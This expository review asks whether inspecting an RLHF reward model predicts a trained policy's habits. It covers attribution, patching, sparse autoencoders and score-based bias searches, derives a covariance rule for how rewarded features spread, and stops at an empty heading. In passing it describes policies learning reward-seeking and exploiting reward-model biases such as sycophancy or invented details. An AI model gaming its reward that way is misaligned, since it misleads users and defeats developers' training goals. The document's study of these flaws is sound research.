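# Whether interpreting a reward model predicts what a policy trained against it learns

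## What would it mean to predict a policy from its reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down, such as a helpful tone. Christiano and colleagues applied it to Atari games in 2017, and OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual approach for language models in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes three stages. Developers first train a model to answer questions, since a raw language model only continues text. They then collect people's comparisons between answers and use them to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring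 answers more likely.

This last stage changes the policy, which is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reward model is finished before the stage begins, so someone could examine it then and try to predict which habits the policy will pick up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists being able to evaluate the reward model in isolation as one benefit of the two-part design for developers. Whether they can learn much about the policy from that evaluation is a separate and harder question.

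### From comparisons to a trained policy

The raw material is a set of preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt x and two responses, and a person (or another model) has marked one of them as better. The usual way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a score r, and that the probability of someone preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the gap:

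P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. To train the reward model, developers minimise the average of the following loss over all pairs, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This formula does not include the reason for a choice. If people picked answers with headers more often because those answers were better organised, the network can lower its loss by giving higher scores for good organisation, for headers, or for both.

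The formula also does not fix the absolute level of the score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding to the score any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A score of 4.2 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

In most implementations, the reward model is a language model whose word-predicting output layer is replaced by a small linear layer, which computes one number from the network's last internal state. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) also lists reward models that write a critique instead of giving a number, and some that do both, but only the scalar kind matters here.

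Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. It averages, over the policy's own responses, the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes a response than the starting model did. A response that has become ten times likelier adds about 2.3β to the cost. A larger β allows less movement. The penalty has two jobs according to Rafailov and colleagues: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

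The same paper introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that, for the objective above, a reward and its best policy determine each other up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. One can therefore put β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) wherever the loss has r(x, y), and train the policy on the preference pairs directly:

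DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

This leaves no separate reward model to interpret before training, so anyone who hopes to predict the policy can examine only the preference data.

### Tools for looking inside a reward model

At each layer, a network represents the text it has processed as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called activations. One can picture the list as a point in a space with as many dimensions. An internal feature is a direction in that space that goes with some property of the text, so that the point lies further along the direction when the property is more marked. A simple way to find one is to compare the activations on texts that have the property with those on texts that lack it. (The word "feature" by itself means something more ordinary: a property of a response that one can measure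 from outside, such as the number of headers.)

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone having to name the property first. It is a small additional network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + b, where h is the activation, dᵢ are the directions, b is a constant, and almost all the strengths fᵢ are zero for any one text. People then label a direction by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. The label is a guess, so a direction labelled "Markdown headers" may respond to any long and orderly answer.

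Attribution splits a score into contributions from the network's parts without changing the network. Nadaf (2026) notes in *reward-lens*, a software library for this purpose, that reward models suit it well. The score is r = w · h + b, where h is the final activation, b is a constant, and w, the reward direction, is the weight vector of the last linear layer. The final activation is the sum of what the parts of each layer added to it, so the score is also a sum, with one term per part. The same method works with a sparse autoencoder. If dᵢ is the decoder vector for feature i, then w · dᵢ is the amount one unit of that feature would add to the score, and computing it doesn't require running the network again. This is strictly true only at the final activation, because later layers transform anything read at an earlier one.

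Activation patching does intervene on the reward model. The experimenter runs the model on a preferred and a dispreferred response, copies one part's activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the score changes. If the preferred response loses its lead when a part's activations are replaced with those from the dispreferred response, the lead depended on that part. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the part is enough to produce the lead. Nadaf keeps attribution and patching results separate in the library because they can disagree. Suppose two parts of a network both detect headers, and a later layer compensates for the loss of either. Attribution credits both parts, but patching either one alone barely changes the score.

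### Four links between a reading and a habit

Suppose a reward model favours headers, meaning that it tends to score a response with Markdown headers above an otherwise similar one without them. A researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on the reward model, finds an internal feature labelled "headers" that points along the reward direction, and predicts that the policy will write more headers. Four things must hold for that prediction to come true for the reason given.

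The internal feature must correspond to something that raises the score, but its label may be wrong or its contribution may have no causal effect. One can check this directly, without access to the internals, by deleting only the headers from a batch of responses and scoring the responses again. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the average fall in score the counterfactual price of the feature.

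The reward for a feature can affect training only through responses that the policy actually produces. Suppose headers add 0.5 to a response's score. If the policy never writes headers, training has no responses with headers to reinforce. If it always writes them, every response gets the same 0.5, so none gains an advantage over the others. If it uses headers mainly in padded answers, its responses with headers might score 0.8 lower on average for other reasons. Even with the 0.5 added, they would score 0.3 lower than those without headers, so training would at first make headers less common, although the reward model favors them. Wang and colleagues distinguish what a reward model values from the incentive that a policy faces. They measure the incentive by how headers and reward vary together across the policy's own responses to one prompt.

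How far behaviour moves in response to the incentive depends on β, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the algorithm. Fifty steps with a heavy KL penalty might barely change how often the policy uses headers. The incentive also changes as the policy does. Once nearly every response has headers, there is little reward left to gain from them, and by then the policy may be writing text unlike anything in the preference data, where the scores depend on different things. A forecast based on the starting policy's responses should therefore be accurate at first and become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point.

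All of this concerns prompts like those used in training. People will use the policy on other prompts, where the reward model no longer scores its answers. A policy that learned to use headers in long explanations might also put them in a condolence letter, depending on what lesson it learned. Its training scores alone can't settle this, because they fit several lessons: use headers, use headers when the answer is long, or do whatever the grader seems to reward. The last of these is reward-seeking, and it could produce behaviour that the reward model never scored.

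If each of the four links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The 80% figure is invented, but the example shows why a correct reading of the reward model is weaker evidence about the policy than it may seem.

### Which evidence, and when

Few studies attempt the whole chain, so it matters where each one starts. An analysis of internals starts from the reward model's activations and weights, and has to establish every link. An analysis of scores gives the reward model different responses and compares their scores. This skips the step from internal feature to score, which avoids errors in labeling features and attributing scores to them. An analysis of the preference data looks at which responses people marked as better, for instance how often the one with headers won. The data comes before the reward model, so for ordinary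 RLHF this analysis also assumes that the reward model learned what the data suggest. For DPO, the preference data is the natural place to start.

People often use "interpreting" to cover both predicting a policy from a reward model's scores and predicting it from the model's internal features. Wang and colleagues forecast policies from scores. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) also uses scores, combining those of a new reward with policies already trained on other rewards to approximate the policy that training on the new reward would produce. Success with either method suggests that policies can be predicted, but it isn't evidence that anyone can predict them from a reward model's internal features, because neither method uses those features.

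The two papers also differ in what they predict. Hamidieh and colleagues try to predict the whole policy, as a distribution that can be sampled from, while Wang and colleagues try to predict particular features and the gap between the reward model's score and a better measure of quality. An even more modest prediction would be only that the policy will use more headers, or that one reward model will lead to more of them than another.

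When a prediction is made matters as much as where it comes from. A researcher explaining a result after training starts with a policy that already writes too many headers, for example, and searches the reward model for the cause. A sparse autoencoder provides thousands of internal features to search, and some will look relevant to almost any habit. The researcher also passes over features that looked just as strong but had no effect on the policy. A prediction fixed before training has to list its candidates in advance, and any of them can turn out to be wrong. Wang and colleagues wrote down their predictions and analysis plan before the main runs, as in preregistration in psychology and medicine, and they label the analyses they added later. One of these, which they call retrospective, applies their method to earlier training runs whose results they already knew. An explanation found after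 training can still be correct, but it hasn't been tested by a prediction that could have failed.

Even a forecast fixed in advance can be too easy to make. RLHF tends to produce longer answers with more formatting anyway, as Lambert describes, so someone who has never seen the reward model could reasonably predict that the policy will write more headers. A forecast has to do better than that guess to count in favour of inspection. It could give the size of the change, identify a reward model under which the policy will write fewer headers, or predict the difference from a comparison run whose reward model lacks the property in question.

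### Why anyone wants a forecast

One reason to predict a policy from its reward model is safety. Nadaf calls the reward model the most safety-critical component of the whole procedure, arguing that a policy inherits the model's wrong preferences "exactly, often amplified". This assumes that the reward model predicts the policy, which is the question at issue. Exact inheritance would require every link above to hold without loss, and an amplified preference is not inherited exactly. Inspection would be worthwhile even if only some of the reward model's flaws reach the policy, because it would be useful to know which ones.

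The other reason is that testing a repair to a reward model is expensive. Teams that find a fault add penalties, retrain the reward model on cleaner data or combine several models, and they learn whether the repair worked only after another run of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues say a run takes hundreds of GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). Their own policy was small, with 1.7 billion parameters, so the 54 runs of their main experiment took only about 770 GPU-hours in all, or 14 each. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute for AI continued one reinforcement-learning run of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. That run rewarded answers that a program can check rather than using a reward model, so the figure is only a guide to scale. Lambert also puts the cost of developing a training recipe at ten to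 a hundred times that of the final few runs.

Scoring responses takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues used under 100 GPU-hours for all their sampling, scoring and reward-model training, compared with about 2,950 for the reinforcement-learning runs they report. A team that finds the header problem at this stage can retrain the reward model and score the same responses again before changing the policy.

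## What can be read inside a reward model, and does it identify causes?

Scoring edited responses can show that headers raise a reward model's score, but only if someone thinks to test headers. People who look inside the model hope to find a fuller list of properties, including ones nobody would have guessed. That list helps predict what a policy will learn only if the properties on it cause the score to change, and the evidence that they do is weaker than you would expect from the algebra of the reward direction.

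### How a score splits over the layers

A reward model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes its score from the activation at the last one. The two models that Nadaf examined, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, have 32 layers each. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Each part adds a vector to a running total. Write e for the vector the total starts from, and aₗ and mₗ for what the attention part and the MLP of layer l add to it. Then

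r = w · e + Σₗ (w · aₗ + w · mₗ) + b

which makes 65 terms and a constant. If the last MLP's term is 5 for the preferred response and 2 for the other, it accounts for 3 points of the lead.

The split is slightly inexact because the model normalises the total before applying the reward direction, and Nadaf leaves this step out of the algebra. In Llama models, normalising means multiplying each coordinate by a fixed factor, which we can fold into w, and dividing the whole vector by a measure of its size. The division doesn't change the relative sizes of the 65 terms within a response, but the divisor differs between responses, so comparing a term across two responses is only approximate. ArmoRM has no single reward direction, because it computes 19 scores for different objectives and mixes them with weights that depend on the prompt. Nadaf uses the average of the 19, which is a cruder approximation.

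Nadaf also stopped the sum partway to see how much of the preferred response's lead had appeared by then, using about 695 preference pairs per model from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. In Skywork, the lead did not reach half its final size until about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached half between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the category of pair, and that point varied a lot within each category. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category that Nadaf reports.

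The preference seems to take shape in the last few MLPs, but knowing this is little help in predicting what a policy will learn. A forecast needs to distinguish between qualities such as helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and on Skywork the ten largest contributors were nearly the same for all four.

### Why attribution and patching disagree

Nadaf then tested whether the parts with the largest terms also mattered most under patching. The test used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation averaged −0.256 on Skywork and −0.027 on ArmoRM, so on this evidence attribution did not predict the effects of patching.

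Each of these averages comes from three pairs rather than 695. Patching all 64 parts takes about half an hour per pair, and Nadaf did it for only one pair in each of three categories, a limitation he acknowledges. The values for Skywork were −0.445 for helpfulness, −0.255 for correctness and −0.067 for safety. Those for ArmoRM were −0.282, 0.125 and 0.075. These six comparisons are enough to show that attribution can fail to predict patching effects, but not how often it does.

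Attribution and patching can disagree even when both are correct, because attribution counts only what a part adds directly to the final score, while patching also includes what later layers do with its output. Suppose an early MLP detects headers and records them in a direction at right angles to w, so its own term is zero. A later MLP uses that record and adds 2 points along w. Attribution gives the early MLP 0 and the later one 2, but patching the early MLP lowers the score by 2 points. Redundancy has the reverse effect, as in the earlier case where two parts both detect headers: a part can have a large term even though patching it changes the score little.

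Nadaf's most detailed example is the helpfulness pair on Skywork. The last MLP had the largest term, 5.60 points, but the first MLP had the largest patching effect, 30.31 points. Patching the late MLPs had almost no effect, which Nadaf attributes to redundancy. Redundancy can't explain the result for the very last MLP, because only the normalisation and the reward direction come after it, so no later layer can compensate. If the last MLP really gives the preferred response 5.6 points of its lead, replacing its output at the last token should reduce that lead by roughly the same amount.

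The library's patching procedure suggests a more ordinary explanation. When two responses differ in length, it copies activations position by position until the shorter one ends. If the preferred response is longer, its last token, which determines the score, keeps its original activation. Patching the last MLP at earlier tokens then can't change the score, whereas patching the first MLP affects everything that depends on those tokens. The 5.60 points may also include an amount that both responses receive, which would cancel under patching. The 30-point effect looks odd too, since the average gap between the two responses in this category was only 6.4 points. Combining one response's words with another's first-layer output probably produces activations that no real text would.

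The patching figures are therefore an unreliable standard for judging attribution. Attribution is still a poor basis for a forecast, because by construction it misses indirect effects. A developer might find a part with a large term that is associated with headers, remove it, and expect the policy to stop adding them. But if other parts also respond to headers, headers will still raise the score. A part with a small term may also matter, since it can act through later layers. Any such reading is a hypothesis that needs to be tested by intervention. When the aim is to predict a policy, editing the response is a better test than editing activations, because the policy can change only the text.

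### Directions for whole concepts

A direction that represents a concept is closer to a habit than a layer is. Nadaf extracted six such directions by contrasting examples, and on Skywork all six pointed partly along the reward direction. The cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. Adding each direction to the activation raised the score linearly. This result mostly repeats the cosine measurement and adds little causal evidence, because by default the library adds the direction at the final layer, where the score is already close to a weighted sum. The slope should then be the cosine times a constant, and for all six concepts it is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine.

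If these directions are taken at face value, a policy trained against Skywork should become wordier and more confident, and should also hedge more. But in Nadaf's scoring tests, Skywork gave lower scores to the longer and the more confident versions of responses with the same content. Each test used only two or three pairs, so neither result is secure. Skywork also gave low scores to flattering agreement with false claims, even though the direction for agreement was positive. Nadaf's explanation is that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. That may be right, but someone who had only the label "agreement" would have predicted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

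Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a more informative test. They removed directions from the activations of five reward models and checked how the scores of real responses changed. To find a direction p, they averaged the final activations of responses with some property, subtracted the average for responses without it, and scaled the result to length one. They then replaced each activation h with h − (p · h)p. Where the last layer is linear, this has the same effect on the score as replacing the reward direction w with w − (w · p)p.

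An experiment on length used school maths problems with a correct answer, an incorrect one, and the correct answer padded from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model was much better at scoring the correct answer above the incorrect one when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models were worse at this when it was padded, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the old bias. Removing the length direction reduced both biases. The models also penalised correct answers that began with an expression of doubt, which lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing a direction for hedging reduced this penalty.

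Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in roughly 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't lower these rates without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. So a single direction can cause a simple bias, but sycophancy, the bias that most worries people, doesn't seem to have one that can be removed without side effects.

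The closest Fein and colleagues came to training a policy was best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers written by a language model. With 64 answers per prompt, removing the length direction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04. Best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged, so it shows only which of the model's existing answers the reward model scores highest. Fein and colleagues say they did not examine how far models learn these biases during RLHF.

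### What sparse autoencoders have found

Contrasting examples can reveal only the properties that someone chose to contrast. Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid this limitation. In 2024, researchers trained them on six layers of a preference model (another name for a reward model) with about seven billion parameters, using 32,000 features per layer. They picked out the 300 most influential features with a fast approximation, then removed those one at a time and reran the model, so their main findings rest on interventions.

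Many of the features were superficial. Those for "I don't know", repeated text and web addresses lowered scores, and removing the "I don't know" feature raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Features for polite exchanges raised scores, so adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its score. Telling users that they were right also raised scores.

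The features explained only part of most of these differences. When the researchers wrote answers designed to isolate one feature, removing that feature usually narrowed the gap in score without closing it. For web addresses, a gap remained even after they removed the five strongest features. They also searched for features in only the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score differences, out of about 155,000, so the features may not be typical of what drives ordinary scores. They did not study a policy trained against the reward model.

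*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses autoencoders more narrowly, to study small changes that reverse a reward model's preference without changing which answer is better, such as a paraphrase or an added sentence calling the answer safe. A classifier detected these reversals much better from autoencoder features than from raw activations, and suppressing the features most activated by the changes reduced the number of wrong preferences. Because the method selects features by how far they shift, nobody has to label them. This makes it useful for repairing scores, but without labels it doesn't show which habit to expect.

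It remains unclear how much of the score a manageable number of features could explain. Nadaf's library can compute w · dᵢ for every feature of an autoencoder, but Nadaf lists this as an experiment still to run. (Researchers have also trained autoencoders on preference data, which is a separate approach because it doesn't examine the reward model at all.)

### Searching for biases with scores alone

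Someone comparing high-scoring and low-scoring answers might notice the thanks and the web addresses without an autoencoder, and could test the hunch by editing the text. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), a different group from the Wang and colleagues who forecast policies, automated this process in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They had also looked for undesirable autoencoder features that raised the reward, but found this less fruitful.

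First, a language model is given several answers to a prompt and their scores, and suggests properties that the better-scoring answers share. Other language models then rewrite answers to add or remove each property while changing as little else as possible. A property counts as a bias if adding it raises the average score but a strong language model used as a judge picks the version without it more than half the time. The method keeps the most promising candidates, generates variations on them and repeats the test.

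Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They searched 20 topics and found 17 candidates across seven of them. Ten of the candidates held up on new prompts. One was that triple spaces between words raised the score. The search had started from the false idea that spelling mistakes raised the score and reached spacing through a series of variations. A follow-up to another candidate found that invented details in answers about events that never happened raised the score by 2.52 points on average, though the judge preferred the answers containing them in only 16% of comparisons. Evidently, methods that don't look inside a reward model can also find properties that nobody would have thought to list.

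The results also depended on the prompts. The reward model scored lists higher in answers to how-to questions, but not across a broad mix of prompts. A policy's incentives would therefore depend on its training prompts, which a single weight for "lists" would not show.

To see what the search might miss, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy added artificial biases to a reward model's scores. The first step was most likely to suggest the right property when some of the sampled answers had it and others didn't. Training can reinforce a property only under much the same condition. The search's later variations can suggest properties that don't meet this condition, which is how the method found triple spaces. A normal language model almost never writes triple spaces, and the researchers warn that, for this reason, a policy may never learn some of the biases they found.

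Explanations based on scores need testing as much as explanations based on internals. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, asked GPT-4o to read pairs of answers and name the behaviours that explained the higher score. They then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, both edits moved the score in the expected direction for only 35% to 38% of the explanations. If the edits had raised or lowered scores at random, about a quarter would have passed. He and colleagues also trained explainers on the results of such tests, and 38% to 48% of their explanations passed. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some of the failures, but plausible explanations of why one answer scored higher are still often wrong or incomplete.

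The studies used different models and tests, so their numbers can't show whether internals or scores reveal more. Scores are practical because they are available even for closed models. They also lead directly to an estimate of how much the reward would change if only one feature of a response changed.

### Values that come from the base model

A reward model starts out as a language model, and some of what it rewards comes from that language model rather than from the preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten reward models, some based on Meta's Llama models and the others on Google's Gemma models, to score one-word answers to 54 questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They took the words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for agency (such as success and ability) and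 communion (such as love and friendship). When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Questions about the worst thing reversed the pattern. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

The original language models already showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, before developers trained them to follow instructions. To rule out other explanations, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped. Bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen remained apart from the Llama one even with that much data.

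This evidence comes from scores and the base models' word probabilities, not from activations inside the reward models. It matters most for forecasts based on preference data, because two reward models trained on identical comparisons can reward different values, and someone who examined only the comparisons could not predict the difference.

Christian and colleagues suggest that the bias carries over to policies, because training should favour the highest-scoring words, but they report no policy training. If a Llama policy trained against a Llama reward model answers "Freedom", that tendency may have come from the policy's own base model. Training the same Gemma policy separately against each kind of reward model would show how much the reward model contributes.

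### The test that Nadaf proposes

Nadaf does propose taking a prediction all the way to a policy. It uses a "distortion index", which is meant to identify the qualities that a policy will sacrifice in pursuit of reward. For each quality, such as honesty, one collects pairs of responses that test it and turns the reward model's score gap on each pair into a number c between 0 and 1. The coverage of the quality is

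C = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…

so two tests with c = 0.5 give a coverage of 0.75. The distortion is 1 − C / C_max, where C_max is the coverage of the best-covered quality. In the proposed experiment, researchers would deliberately leave one quality out of the evaluation, compute the index, train a policy against the reward model and check whether the predicted quality is the one that gets worse. Nadaf calls this the boldest test the library affords and lists it among the experiments not yet run.

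The index uses only scores, so even a success wouldn't show that reading internals helps. The experiment also needs a control, because a quality without any test pairs gets a distortion of 1 regardless of the reward model, and the index could therefore flag honesty simply because nobody tested it. The control should be a second reward model that scores honest answers well but also lacks test pairs for honesty. If honesty declined only under the first model, the index's warning would be correct for that model and a false alarm for the second.

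## How does a reward turn into a change in behaviour?

An accurate interpretation of a reward model shows how much a feature changes a response's score, for instance that headers add one unit. How much the policy changes also depends on what it already writes, and on how long and how hard developers train it. A short derivation gives the exact change for an idealised policy, whose probabilities training can set to any values.

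### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt, so that we can leave x out of the notation. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all responses y. This is the expected reward minus the KL penalty. To find the maximum, Rafailov and colleagues define a new distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

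Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

The best policy is therefore the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to add up to one, which is called an exponential tilt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Without the penalty, the starting model would not affect the optimum, and the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

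Errors in the score pass through the same exponential. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models that score single steps of reasoning. If β is 0.2 and the reward model overrates a response by one unit, the tilt makes that response e⁵ (about 148) times more likely, relative to the others, than it should be.

### One price, two starting points

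Now let β = 1, and suppose headers add exactly one unit to the score while nothing else affects it. The tilt multiplies the probability of every response with headers by e, about 2.718, and leaves the others alone before rescaling. If a share p of responses has headers at the start, the share at the optimum is

p* = p·e / (p·e + 1 − p)

If 40% of responses have headers before training, the share rises to 1.087 / 1.687, or about 64%. If 0.1% have them, it rises to about 0.27%. The reward for headers is the same in both cases, but the first policy gains 24 percentage points and the second gains 0.17. Users would notice the first change and probably not the second. Someone who understood the reward model perfectly but had never sampled from the policy couldn't predict which change would occur.

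*SAGE* (2026) describes the same effect in models trained to reason, where unusual lines of reasoning can stay rare even though they earn a reward.

This depends on β, though. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a formula for the reward gap that the best of several competing strategies needs to reach a given share. If we apply it to headers, a feature found in 0.1% of responses reaches half of them at the optimum when it earns about 6.9 times β in extra reward. With one unit of extra reward and β = 0.1, the share is 96%. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.005 in their main runs, so an extra reward of only 0.035 would be enough to reach half. With a small β, a rare rewarded feature therefore stays rare only if training stops well short of the optimum.

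### The covariance rule

The same reasoning works for any feature f, whether it is a count or a yes-or-no property. Its mean at the optimum is E[f · exp(r/β)] / Z, where E averages over the starting model's responses to the prompt. Since Z is the average of exp(r/β), subtracting the starting mean of f leaves

change in the mean of f = Cov(f, exp(r/β)) / Z

Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Here it is positive when responses with more of the feature tend to have a larger exp(r/β). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that this formula holds exactly in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, and use it to analyse when training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs.

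A simpler version holds when the scores for a prompt differ by little compared with β. We can subtract the prompt's average score from r without changing the optimum. Then exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to 1, so

change in the mean of f ≈ (1/β) · Cov(f, r)

This is the covariance predictor. It is a first-order result, meaning that it keeps only the term proportional to r/β and drops the higher powers. For a feature that is either present or absent,

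Cov(f, r) = p(1 − p) × (average score with the feature − average score without it)

The effect of rarity comes from the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when 40% of responses have headers and about 0.001 when 0.1% do. The factor also shrinks when nearly every response has headers. With a gap of one unit and β = 1, the approximation compares with the exact result as follows.

| Starting share | Share at the optimum | First-order forecast |
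| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 23% | 19% |
| 40% | 64% | 64% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

The other factor is the gap in average score between answers with and without the feature, which isn't the same as the effect of the feature itself on the score. In the earlier case of headers in padded answers, adding a header raised the score, but answers with headers scored 0.3 lower on average. The covariance is therefore negative, and the rule correctly predicts fewer headers at first.

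The covariance has to be computed within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. Suppose a reward model gives every answer to a how-to question three points more than any poem, and the policy uses headers in how-to answers but not in poems. Across all responses, headers and score are correlated. But the three points depend only on the prompt, so they cancel within each prompt, and training doesn't push the policy to add headers anywhere.

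If a developer edits the reward model, subtracting the forecast for the old model from the forecast for the new one gives the covariance of the feature with the change in score, r_new − r_old. These formulas use only responses and their scores, so interpreting the reward model's internals can contribute only by helping to predict those scores.

### How far the policy gets

At the optimum, the constant in front of the covariance is 1/β. Early in training it is something else. Algorithms for this stage typically compare each response with other responses to the same prompt, and the difference in score is the response's advantage, A. An idealised training step is

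π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(η A(y))

where η is an effective learning rate. This is another exponential tilt, with η in place of 1/β, so one small step changes the mean of a feature by about η · Cov(f, r). After t steps the constant is about ηt, provided the covariance has stayed roughly the same. It doesn't involve β, because the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and at first it has hardly moved. Wang and colleagues point out that biologists know this formula from the Price equation, in which a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with reproductive success.

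Their derivation also connects the two values. If the policy can change only along one feature, the constant after t steps is

κ(t) = (1 − exp(−ηβt)) / β

This is close to ηt when t is small and approaches 1/β when t is large. If η = 0.01 and β = 1, a policy that starts with headers in 40% of its responses uses them in 42.3% after ten steps and ends near 64%. With β = 0.5, the share is 42.4% after ten steps but ends near 83%. The effect of β would therefore be almost undetectable in a short trial run.

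In practice, η has to be estimated from a training run, because it isn't the learning rate that developers set in the optimiser. The covariances alone are enough to forecast which features will rise, which will fall and which will move most, but predicting the number of headers requires at least one fitted constant. Wang and colleagues found constants between 41 and 49 for their main features after 200 steps, far below 1/β, which was 200.

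A policy can stop short of the optimum and lose very little. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a policy's shortfall from the best possible value of the objective as exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). With β = 0.005, a policy at a KL divergence of 10 from the optimum falls short by only 0.05 units of reward. Two policies can therefore do almost equally well on the objective but write very differently.

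### Features that rise without a price

Suppose again that β = 1, that headers are worth one unit and that 40% of responses have them. Closing summaries are worth nothing, but they appear in 50% of responses with headers and 10% of those without, or 26% overall. The tilt raises the share of responses with headers to 64.4%. Within each group, it multiplies the probability of every response by the same factor, so summaries still appear in 50% of responses with headers and 10% of those without. The overall share of summaries rises to 0.644 × 50% + 0.356 × 10%, or about 36%, because headers have become more common and summaries often appear with them.

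Summaries can become more common even if the reward model penalises them. With a penalty of 0.2, their share still rises from 26% to 31%. Under much stronger optimisation (β = 0.1), it falls to 12% because the policy then favours headers without summaries. Predicting the direction of change from each feature's reward or penalty alone would have been wrong in the first case and right in the second.

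When the score is a weighted sum of features, r = Σ pⱼfⱼ, with pⱼ now standing for the price of feature j, the rule becomes

change in the mean of fₖ ≈ κ · Σ pⱼ Cov(fₖ, fⱼ)

The term with j = k is the feature's reward weight times its variance, and the other terms come from features that occur with it. So a list of reward weights can be enough for a forecast only if it is complete and comes with the covariances from the policy's own responses.

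Real scores don't always add up this way. Wang and colleagues deleted formatting from 18,537 responses and measured how far their reward model's score fell. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028, and deleting all of them lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum. Either kind of formatting can partly substitute for the other, so testing them one at a time understates their combined effect. Taking the covariance with the whole score avoids this problem because it doesn't require splitting the score into separate contributions.

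### When the assumptions fail

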